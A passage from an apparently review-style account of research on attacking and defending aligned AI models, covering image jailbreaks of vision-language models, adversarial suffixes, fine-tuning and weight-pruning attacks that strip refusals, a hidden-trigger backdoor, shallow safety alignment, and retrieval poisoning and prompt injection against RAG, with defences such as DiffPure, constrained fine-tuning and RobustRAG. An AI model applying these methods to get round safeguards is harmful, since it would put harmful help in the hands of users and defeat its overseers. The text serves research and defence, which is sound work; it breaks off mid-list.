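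The sentences insulted one gender, one race and humanity in general, and the researchers had obtained them from an early language model without safety training. An attacker then shows the model the finished image together with a harmful request that played no part in the optimisation.

Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model by training some of its input vectors without changing its weights. Prompt tuning can teach a model a new task from a few examples. They reasoned that an image could teach a model harmful behaviour in the same way, with the 66 sentences as the examples.

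### What the image did to MiniGPT-4

To test this, they wrote 40 harmful instructions of four kinds, sampled ten answers to each, and judged by hand whether each answer complied. The table gives the share that did.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda photograph | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered by up to 16 levels | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
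| Altered by up to 32 levels | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered by up to 64 levels | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Image with no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Surprisingly, the image's effect went beyond what the 66 sentences covered. None of them was about disinformation or crime, yet the image made the model much more willing to help with both (the middle columns). The identity attacks also covered religious groups, disabled people and others that the sentences had not mentioned.

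With an ordinary photograph (first row), MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or help with violence. Its language model, Vicuna, had learned refusals only by imitating ChatGPT conversations. The experiment therefore shows that an image can make unreliable refusals much rarer, but not how it would affect a model that almost always refuses. The test was also small. The percentages in the last column suggest that it covered only three instructions.

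A larger, automated test used 1,225 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to draw out offensive continuations. An output counted as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5 on at least one of six attributes, such as threats or profanity. The share of toxic outputs rose from 34.8% with the ordinary photograph to 53.6% with the most restricted image and 67.2% with the 64-level one. With a second classifier, the increase was similar, from 29.1% to 61.4%.

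Qi and colleagues also ran this test on the vision-language model LLaVA, using a version built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Without an attack, only 9.2% of the outputs were toxic. The best image raised this to 52.3%. This is stronger evidence than the MiniGPT-4 results that the attack works against a well-trained model, but the test measured offensive continuations rather than useful help with a crime.

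A third test used 1,000 requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's answers when the request came with an ordinary image and at most 24.7% when it came with an altered one. Two other automatic raters also found increases, but their totals differed widely, and one flagged 36.3% of answers before any attack. The measured size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the rater.

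### Text attacks catch up

For comparison, Qi and colleagues replaced the image's 32 vectors with 32 tokens of text and optimised the tokens for the same loss. This took about 12 times as much computing and reached a worse loss than even the most restricted image. The text still raised compliance in three of the four categories, but it halved compliance with requests about violence and crime. Qi and colleagues warned that better methods for searching over text might narrow the gap.

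Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) released the first of two other closely related papers that summer, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, in June, shortly after the Princeton paper. They asked whether models trained to be harmless stay harmless under deliberate attack. They tried two existing text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, and neither succeeded against Vicuna more than 8% of the time.

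That could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known answers. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2, an older model, produce a rare output, then tested whether the attacks could find such inputs too. The better attack solved 11.1% of the cases, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was safe. Several of these researchers had long doubted tests of image defences for the same reason.

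Their image attacks worked every time on the three open vision-language models they tested, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, but their aim was narrower than Princeton's. They optimised an image to make the model begin its response with a particular toxic phrase, and counted a success if the phrase appeared. They did not focus on finding one image that would work for many requests. Because image attacks could make the models produce harmful output, they conjectured that a better text attack could too.

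A month later, Zou, Wang, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) confirmed it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attack ends a harmful request with a suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like nonsense. It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, tests many of them and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to start its answer by agreeing.

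Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with LLaMA-2-Chat. They also ran AutoPrompt, the older method that Qi and colleagues had adapted for their text comparison. AutoPrompt did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on LLaMA-2-Chat. It made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string 25% of the time, compared with 88% for Zou's method. So at least part of the gap the Princeton researchers measured between image and text attacks came from the search method they used for text.

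The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. A single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of 388 requests for GPT-3.5, 29.1% for GPT-4 and 1.8% for Claude 2. Counting a request as successful if any of several suffixes worked raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. Without an attack, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and zero. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may explain why suffixes optimised on it worked so well on OpenAI's models.

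The wider field was ready to apply gradient attacks to aligned language models, and three teams did so within about five weeks. The Princeton paper was the first, and its distinctive finding was how broadly a single image worked.

### Images transfer badly between models

Qi and colleagues also tested their images on models they had not optimised them for. InstructBLIP, the third model in the study, uses a version of Vicuna, as MiniGPT-4 does. The table gives the share of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts.

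| Image optimised on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

These figures overstate how well the attacks transfer, because each one comes from the best of four images. The group's black-box results on road signs had similarly come from the better sign of each pair. The full results in the appendix cover 24 combinations of image and new target, and in seven of them the outputs were less toxic than with no attack. All seven involved LLaVA, either as the source of the image or as the target. The eight transfers between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP all raised toxicity. The paper's statement that the attacks consistently increased toxicity in other models is therefore too strong.

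*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), a much larger study, was more discouraging for attackers. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues worked with more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built. They also set a stricter test, in which another language model, Claude 3 Opus, had to judge an answer both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful goal.

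Every optimised image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had been through safety training. Almost none worked on any other model, even one that shared a vision encoder or language model with the original target. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on a ninth.

Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and one trained on extra data, an image made for the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Images optimised on eight near-copies of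 a target transferred strongly, except when the target's training had an additional first stage that adjusted only the link between the vision encoder and the language model. This suggests that the link strongly affects transfer.

They tentatively suggest that image attacks are hard to reuse on other models because an image can vary in so many ways. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, while a suffix of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁰. With so many options, the optimiser can easily find an image that works by exploiting the peculiarities of a single model. Breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one, which fits this explanation.

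Schaeffer and colleagues rate the Princeton transfer results as partial, because higher toxicity in a new model is not a full jailbreak. They also explain how a missing baseline can mislead. Another team presented a harmful answer from LLaVA as proof that its image transferred, but LLaVA gave almost the same answer to the same request with no image. Qi and colleagues did report how their models behaved without an attack.

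The question is still open, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transfer is impossible. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025), Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues optimised a single image to make models begin their answers by agreeing, with success rates of up to 93% on some models. They report that images optimised on several models at once also worked on architectures they had not used. Schaeffer and colleagues' eight-model images failed to transfer, and differences in how the two teams optimised images and judged answers could explain some of this conflict.

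Attackers without access to a model's weights can instead put readable text in an image. In *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) show such an image jailbreaking GPT-4o. They also propose a detector that splits an image into two regions and compares how random the pixels are in each, since pasted text or artificial elements often make one region differ from the other. They designed it for two known attacks and acknowledge that there are many ways around it.

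### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Qi and colleagues considered defences from earlier work on images, including the group's own PatchCleanser, and judged most of them unsuitable. Adversarial training and certified defences require too much computation at the scale of a language model. Most defences are also designed for a fixed list of labels, whereas a chatbot can write anything. Many are designed for small changes to the image, but someone jailbreaking a model for their own use has no reason to keep the change small.

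They instead tested DiffPure, which cleans the image before the model receives it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, had introduced it for classifiers. DiffPure first mixes the image x with random noise η:

xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

A diffusion model then removes the noise to reconstruct a clean image from xₜ. The noise should hide the attacker's fine pattern while leaving the main shapes visible. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases, though this doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will be right afterwards. More noise also destroys more of the picture, so the defender must choose a level that removes the attack and keeps the content.

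The table gives MiniGPT-4's share of toxic outputs at three noise levels, measured by √(1 − α). With an ordinary photograph, the share was 34.8%.

| Image | No defence | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered by up to 16 levels | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| Altered by up to 32 levels | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| Altered by up to 64 levels | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
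| Image with no limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

At the middle level, toxicity returned to within three percentage points of normal for every image. Qi and colleagues wrote that all three levels were effective, but the most restricted image kept most of its effect at the other two levels. They measured only toxicity, so the results don't show how well MiniGPT-4 could describe a cleaned picture.

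Qi and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack against DiffPure. They had optimised the images against MiniGPT-4 alone, and they warned that an attacker who also accounted for DiffPure might succeed. The test was incomplete by the standard the group applied to its own BaDExpert that year, though DiffPure was someone else's defence and the paper's main claim was about the attack. Qi and colleagues also pointed out that cleaning images protects only models that a company hosts, because anyone running an open model can skip that step.

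Their warning was justified, at least for classifiers. Nie and colleagues had tested DiffPure with gradients computed through the whole denoising process and reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. Such gradients are hard to use because the process is long, random and memory-intensive. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed to get around these obstacles. *ADBM* (2024) describes a simpler attack, which runs PGD for many steps with exact gradients and averages over random draws, as Athalye and colleagues had proposed. This attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%, from 51.13% in an earlier re-test. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had achieved about the same accuracy in 2017. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, still lists DiffPure as the standard defence of its kind for images, but notes that attacks through the full denoising process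 can break it.

### Noise and newer models

Some of the original effect may not have needed optimisation. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, repeated the Princeton toxicity test with random noise added to the pictures. MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs rose from 34.8% to 44.1%, and those of a newer model, InternVL2, from 50.5% to 57.2%. An optimised image raised the rate much further, to as much as 67.2% on MiniGPT-4, so noise can't explain the whole attack. But a picture with random noise would have been a fairer baseline than a clean photograph.

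The same result may explain why cleaning sometimes failed, since DiffPure can leave some noise behind. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the vision encoder on noisy pictures, together with examples of safe answers. MiniGPT-4's toxic outputs fell to 16.0% on clean pictures and 16.5% on noisy ones, with no loss on a general test of usefulness. InternVL2's fell to 29.9% and 34.5%, but its usefulness score dropped from 59.9% to 56.2%. They report that combining the fine-tuned models with DiffPure also greatly weakened optimised attacks.

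By 2026 researchers were testing these defences on agents, which act on what they see. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, built an agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a current open model, and had it choose among five products on a web page. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product so that the agent would pick it. This is the same kind of pixel attack used in image jailbreaks, but it is not a jailbreak because the agent has nothing to refuse.

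Diffusion purifiers usually shrink each picture to 256 by 256 pixels first, which made small text unreadable. Even without an attack, this lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Lin and colleagues avoided most of this loss by cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at full size. On the shopping pages, one such purifier kept 85.0% of choices correct under attack and lowered accuracy without an attack by three points. Simple measures such as JPEG compression kept at most 40.0% correct under attack for the same loss of accuracy.

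The 85.0% figure applies to attackers who did not know about the purifier. Knowing about a defence can make an attack much more effective. According to Lin and colleagues, JPEG compression cut the success rate of an earlier attack on a Qwen3-VL model from 93.3% to 21.6%, but optimising the image to survive compression raised it to 53.3%.

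## Attacks through fine-tuning and weights, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 members of the group began studying attackers who change a language model itself, rather than the pictures it receives. OpenAI had opened a service that August for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a customer's own examples, and Meta had published the weights of Llama-2 with a recipe for training it further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether these models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

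### An attacker who supplies the training data

In these fine-tuning attacks, the attacker writes training examples to produce a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The provider runs the training with its usual settings and, for a commercial model, keeps the weights private. In the group's earlier backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the attacker also supplied data for someone else to train on, but controlled only a small part of the dataset. A customer of a fine-tuning service can write all the training data and then use the finished model.

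Fine-tuning solves

min over Δθ of Σᵢ −log p( aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ )

Here θ is the aligned model's weights, and Δθ is the change to them. Each example has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's message uᵢ and the reply aᵢ that the model should learn. The group's image attack had lowered the same kind of loss by changing pixels instead of weights.

To measure the effect, Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share rated 5, the most harmful. The starting figures vary because each data set had its own system prompt.

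| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

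Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama-2 took five weight updates. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. They also remained capable and did slightly better than before on some tasks.

The obedience examples contained nothing harmful, but they taught the model to put following instructions ahead of everything else. Qi and colleagues designed them to get past a filter on training data, which made them an adaptive attack. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. However, the filter OpenAI was using at the time also let the openly harmful examples through. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

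### Harm from innocent training data

Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and a single training pass through either one weakened both models' refusals. A company could therefore damage a model's safety without noticing while adapting it for, say, a school tutoring service.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Qi and colleagues had first removed about 1,900 safety-related examples from Alpaca's 52,000 and about 400 from Dolly, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. Training on Alpaca with larger steps and smaller batches than Meta recommends raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 46.4%, whereas extra passes through the data made little difference. On AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, a simple search for refusal phrases put Llama-2's rate after Alpaca at only 5.2%.

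Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations but tested neither. The model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse.

Qi and colleagues tested some remedies. Mixing 100 examples of refusals into the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 refusals to Alpaca cut it from 31.8% to 22.1%. None of the remedies made the model as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. A provider could also test each fine-tuned model before releasing it, but they showed that a model can pass such a test and still comply with harmful requests when a hidden trigger is present.

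That last result is the clearest reuse of backdoor ideas in the group's work on fine-tuning. The appendix that describes it cites Gu's stop-sign attack. It also cites the group's 2022 paper on latent separability, but only in passing, for the point that neural networks have more weights than they need. The two papers that followed in 2024 have weaker links to earlier backdoor research. One cites no backdoor papers. The other tests its remedy against the hidden-trigger attack, but it cites only the 2023 paper for that attack and cites none of the group's work on classifiers.

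### The small share of weights that carries refusal

If five updates can undo a model's safety training, refusal may depend on only a small part of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for that part in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. In their threat model, the attacker has an open model's weights and can delete some of them, but does no training.

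They borrowed a score from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by removing weights it can do without. For a weight W and a loss L,

importance( W ) = average over examples of | W · ∂L/∂W |

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Wei and colleagues computed this once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. Many weights scored highly on both, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores therefore wrecked the model. Its average accuracy on six tests of reading and reasoning fell from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

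The useful step was to subtract one list from the other:

safety-critical weights = ( top q% for refusals ) − ( top p% for ordinary instructions )

Setting fewer than 3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights to zero in this way raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Guessing scores about 38% on these tests, so a fall from 58% to near 50% would remove a good part of the model's advantage over guessing, though the paper describes the loss as mild.

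A second method, which gave cleaner evidence, breaks each layer's weight matrix into simple components called ranks, then removes those that matter for refusals and are orthogonal to the ones that matter for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusals. One such change raised the attack success rate to 71% with accuracy still at 58%. With the same change, adding an adversarial suffix to the request raised the success rate to 97%.

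Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the reply lacked common refusal phrases, so a garbled or useless reply would count too. They tested only two sizes of Llama-2 chat model, because few other open models had received such extensive safety training. The 3% and 2.5% figures may not hold for models trained differently.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights during fine-tuning, an obvious defence, gave little protection. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with about two thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing that many helped noticeably only with ten training examples, where it cut the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. The result also counts against the simplest version of their own explanation, that fine-tuning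 undermines safety by damaging a few fragile weights, because protecting those weights should then have stopped the attack.

The 94% is hard to reconcile with the 5.2% that Qi and colleagues had measured after a full pass through Alpaca, because both measurements used requests from the same collection and a similar test. Differences in the training settings probably explain much of the gap.

### Alignment in the first tokens of a reply

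Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the weakness in the model's replies rather than its weights. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on those before it. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A refusal is the natural continuation of such an opening, so safety training could succeed by changing the opening and little else. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

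To measure it, they compared each aligned model with its base model, the version that had learned only to predict text. They paired every request x with a harmful answer y from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared their predictions for token k:

D_k = Σ over tokens v of π_aligned( v ) · log( π_aligned( v ) / π_base( v ) )

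Here π(v) is the probability a model gives to v as the next token. The quantity above is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, it was high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards, when the aligned model predicted nearly the same text as the model without safety training.

Qi and colleagues confirmed this by changing how the models' replies began. Llama-2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The aligned Llama-2 almost never gave a harmful reply on its own, but did so 42.1% of the time when they started its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% with the first 40.

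Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to go deeper. People who write example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon opens nearly all of them with a refusal and so is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. In the extreme case, for a harmful answer h with first token h₁,

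p( h | x ) = p( h₁ | x ) · p( rest of h | x, h₁ ) = 0 × 1 = 0

The answer has no chance of appearing, yet the model would complete it with certainty if anything produced the first token.

Several attacks fit this account. Zou and colleagues' suffixes make the model likely to start by agreeing, and sampling many replies with unusual settings sometimes produces a different opening by chance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. Six updates on 100 such examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

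The account also suggests a more specific reason why fine-tuning on harmless data makes models less safe. Aligned models have learned to open helpful replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a data set of summaries or database queries have no such opening. This mismatch produces a large loss on the first tokens and therefore large changes to the weights, which may disturb refusals because they also start in those tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on summaries of conversations, the rate of harmful replies reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. This early rise is consistent with the explanation, which they present as a hypothesis.

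### Training a model to recover

If alignment is shallow because models never practise recovering from a bad start, they can be given that practice. Qi and colleagues built training examples from a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that begins abruptly after them. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with

min over θ of α · average[ −log π( r | x, h₁…h_k ) ] + (1 − α) · average[ −log π( y′ | x′ ) ]

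The second term pairs ordinary instructions x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′ to keep the model useful. They set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful requests. The value of k was zero half the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise a random number up to 100.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
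| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on obedience examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

The model lost little usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. KL divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended.

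The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, because the model had trained on openings of this kind and length. The suffix attack is a better test of whether the benefit extends beyond such openings. Qi and colleagues optimised new suffixes against the retrained model, but the suffixes were still meant to make it begin by agreeing, which no longer helps an attacker as much. An adaptive attack would target a later part of the reply, and they acknowledge that such attacks might succeed. The retrained model still failed more than half the time after deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

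They could not build recovery examples into the original safety training because Meta had not released the data or methods it used. Adding the examples to a finished model may be less effective.

### Holding the first tokens in place

The other remedy is for companies that run a fine-tuning service. It lets the customer's data change most of the reply freely but resists changes to the opening:

min over θ of Σ over t of −( 2/βₜ ) · log σ( βₜ · log( π_θ( yₜ ) / π_aligned( yₜ ) ) )

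Here yₜ is token t of a training reply, and its two probabilities come from the model being trained and the original aligned model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets how strongly the method limits change at position t.

The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ · log( π_aligned( yₜ ) / π_θ( yₜ ) ) )

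At the start, the two models are identical and every wₜ is 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, its weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as likely as in the original model, a β of 2 reduces wₜ to about 0.02, so the model almost stops learning from that token. With a β of 0.1, wₜ is still about 0.89.

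With this objective, 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful replies to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The obedience examples raised it to 8.1% instead of 79.5%, and the hidden-trigger attack succeeded 10.9% of the time instead of 90.9%. Gemma did at least as well as Llama-2 on two of the three attacks and reached 9.1% on the obedience examples. Both models still learned three harmless tasks about as well as under ordinary fine-tuning, except that Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

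A weak constraint on every token left the attack success rate at 86.2% after harmful fine-tuning. A strong constraint on every token cut it to 0.5% but also reduced accuracy in mathematics to 2.1%. Only the first five tokens needed a strong constraint, which is good evidence for the shallow-alignment account.

Some of the protection in these runs, however, came from a warm-up, in which the size of the updates grew gradually over the first ten steps. Without it, the constrained model's rate was 29.1% after the harmful examples and 69.6% after the obedience ones. After training on innocent data, in this case summaries, the warm-up alone cut the rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, and adding the constraint lowered it only to 3.2%, so a customer with no bad intentions might get most of the protection from the warm-up alone.

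Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it without the constraint. Tamper-resistant models are meant to stay safe even after such training, and members of the group later re-tested some of the methods used to build them.

### Models and services of 2025 and 2026

Providers now screen customers' training data more carefully than OpenAI did in 2023, so the original success rates are a poor guide to current services. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, mainly at the Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI, therefore returned to the question in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). They tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, which hosted Claude, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

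Murphy and colleagues removed the safeguards from all of these models. Their most effective attack brought the models close to the maximum score on a test of how specific and convincing harmful answers are. Most of the OpenAI models they checked kept their general knowledge, and several newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. A training run on a commercial model cost $50 on average, which is still cheap but far more than the $0.20 in 2023.

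Two surveys from 2026 still treat fine-tuning services as a way to attack models whose weights are secret. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past several layers of defence, including checks on the data and on the finished model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* reports that some data sets with no openly harmful content can erode alignment about as much as malicious ones. The 2023 threat model therefore remains current, although the models attacked are well behind the best of late 2026.

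Protecting the opening of a reply looks less sufficient than it did in 2024. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that defences of the first few tokens easily stopped earlier attacks that used harmless-looking data, but did little against a newer one or against openly harmful data. The defences it tested enforced a refusal at the start of the reply, so the result does not directly overturn the 4.6% from constrained fine-tuning, but it does show that fine-tuning can change more than the opening. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) criticises constrained fine-tuning and similar defences for needing hand-chosen settings and behaving erratically on borderline requests. Work on the idea continues, for example in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which constrains safety-related tokens during fine-tuning.

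The finding that alignment is concentrated in the first tokens has held up better. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) repeats the test with harmful openings and again finds that longer openings succeed more often. Researchers have since proposed deeper causes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to incomplete safety training at later token positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) points to language models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, which could leave them open to attacks beyond the opening.

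Even while a model continues a harmful answer, its internal activity may indicate that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a reply, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model's internal activity at that marker separates harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the reply gets longer. A defence could use that signal without retraining the model to recover from a harmful start.

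Other papers change the safety training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents safety examples in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 2.7 times that of a standard method, and the models resisted harmful openings better. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. It has the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment.

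Outsiders can't check the strongest commercial models this way, because the measurement requires a model's full token probabilities and its base version.

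## Proved defences for language models that read retrieved text, 2024 to 2026

Many chatbots and search engines look up documents before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a collection or the web for the few passages most relevant to a question and passes them to the language model with the question. The model can then use newer or more specialised facts than its training data contained, but anyone who can publish a web page or edit the collection can influence the answer.

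An attacker may plant a false statement (corpus poisoning) or an instruction to give a particular answer (prompt injection). *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a 90% success rate from planting five texts per question in a collection of millions. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wagner and colleagues (2024) planted one passage among ten, with its message repeated ten times. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions about current events when the passage contained an instruction, and to 76% when it contained a false claim.

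The same paper introduced RobustRAG, a defence with a proof. Its authors included Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal, who had built the patch defences, and David Wagner of Berkeley, who had helped break many image defences.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG has the model answer the question once for each passage, using only that passage. An attacker who controls one of ten passages can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers. The defence then has to combine the answers so that a few bad ones can't decide the result.

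For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. Free text is harder, because a simple vote would treat "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different answers. One of RobustRAG's two methods therefore counts keywords:

1. Ask the model to answer from each passage, or to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Extract the informative words and phrases from each answer, counting each one only once per answer.
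3. Keep the keywords that appear in at least μ answers.
4. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords, without the passages, and ask for a final answer.

The threshold is

μ = min( α · n , β )

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3.

Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest. The attacker plants one passage about Mount Fuji, which pushes the tenth-ranked passage off the list. Of the nine genuine passages left, six lead the model to answer "Everest", one leads it to answer "K2", and two yield no usable answer. The planted passage leads it to answer "Fuji". That makes eight answers, so μ is 1.6 and a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. The model therefore receives only "Everest".

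The other method works while the model writes its answer and needs the model's token probabilities. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds these up across passages. The defence picks the token with the highest total if it leads the second-highest by more than a margin η. Otherwise it uses the token the model would choose with no passages, which an attacker can't influence. One planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, whatever text it contains.

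### What the certificate proves

Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert up to k′ passages with any content anywhere among the k retrieved, and knows the defence completely. The attacker can't alter or reorder the genuine passages. The certificate is the worst score the attacker can force:

τ = min over r in R of M( r , g )

Here R is the set of all answers the defence could give under any such attack, g is the reference answer, and M scores an answer against g. The attacker has endless choices of text, but combining the answers securely can make R small enough to examine.

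In the mountain example, "Everest" survives whatever the attacker writes. A new name never survives, because its count cannot exceed one. But the planted passage could support "K2", raising its count to two. The model therefore receives either "Everest" alone or "Everest, K2". If it answers correctly from both lists, no single planted passage can make the defence fail on this question.

For the token method, let A and B be the two highest totals from the genuine passages. There are four cases:

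- If A − B > η + k′, the defence always picks the leading token.
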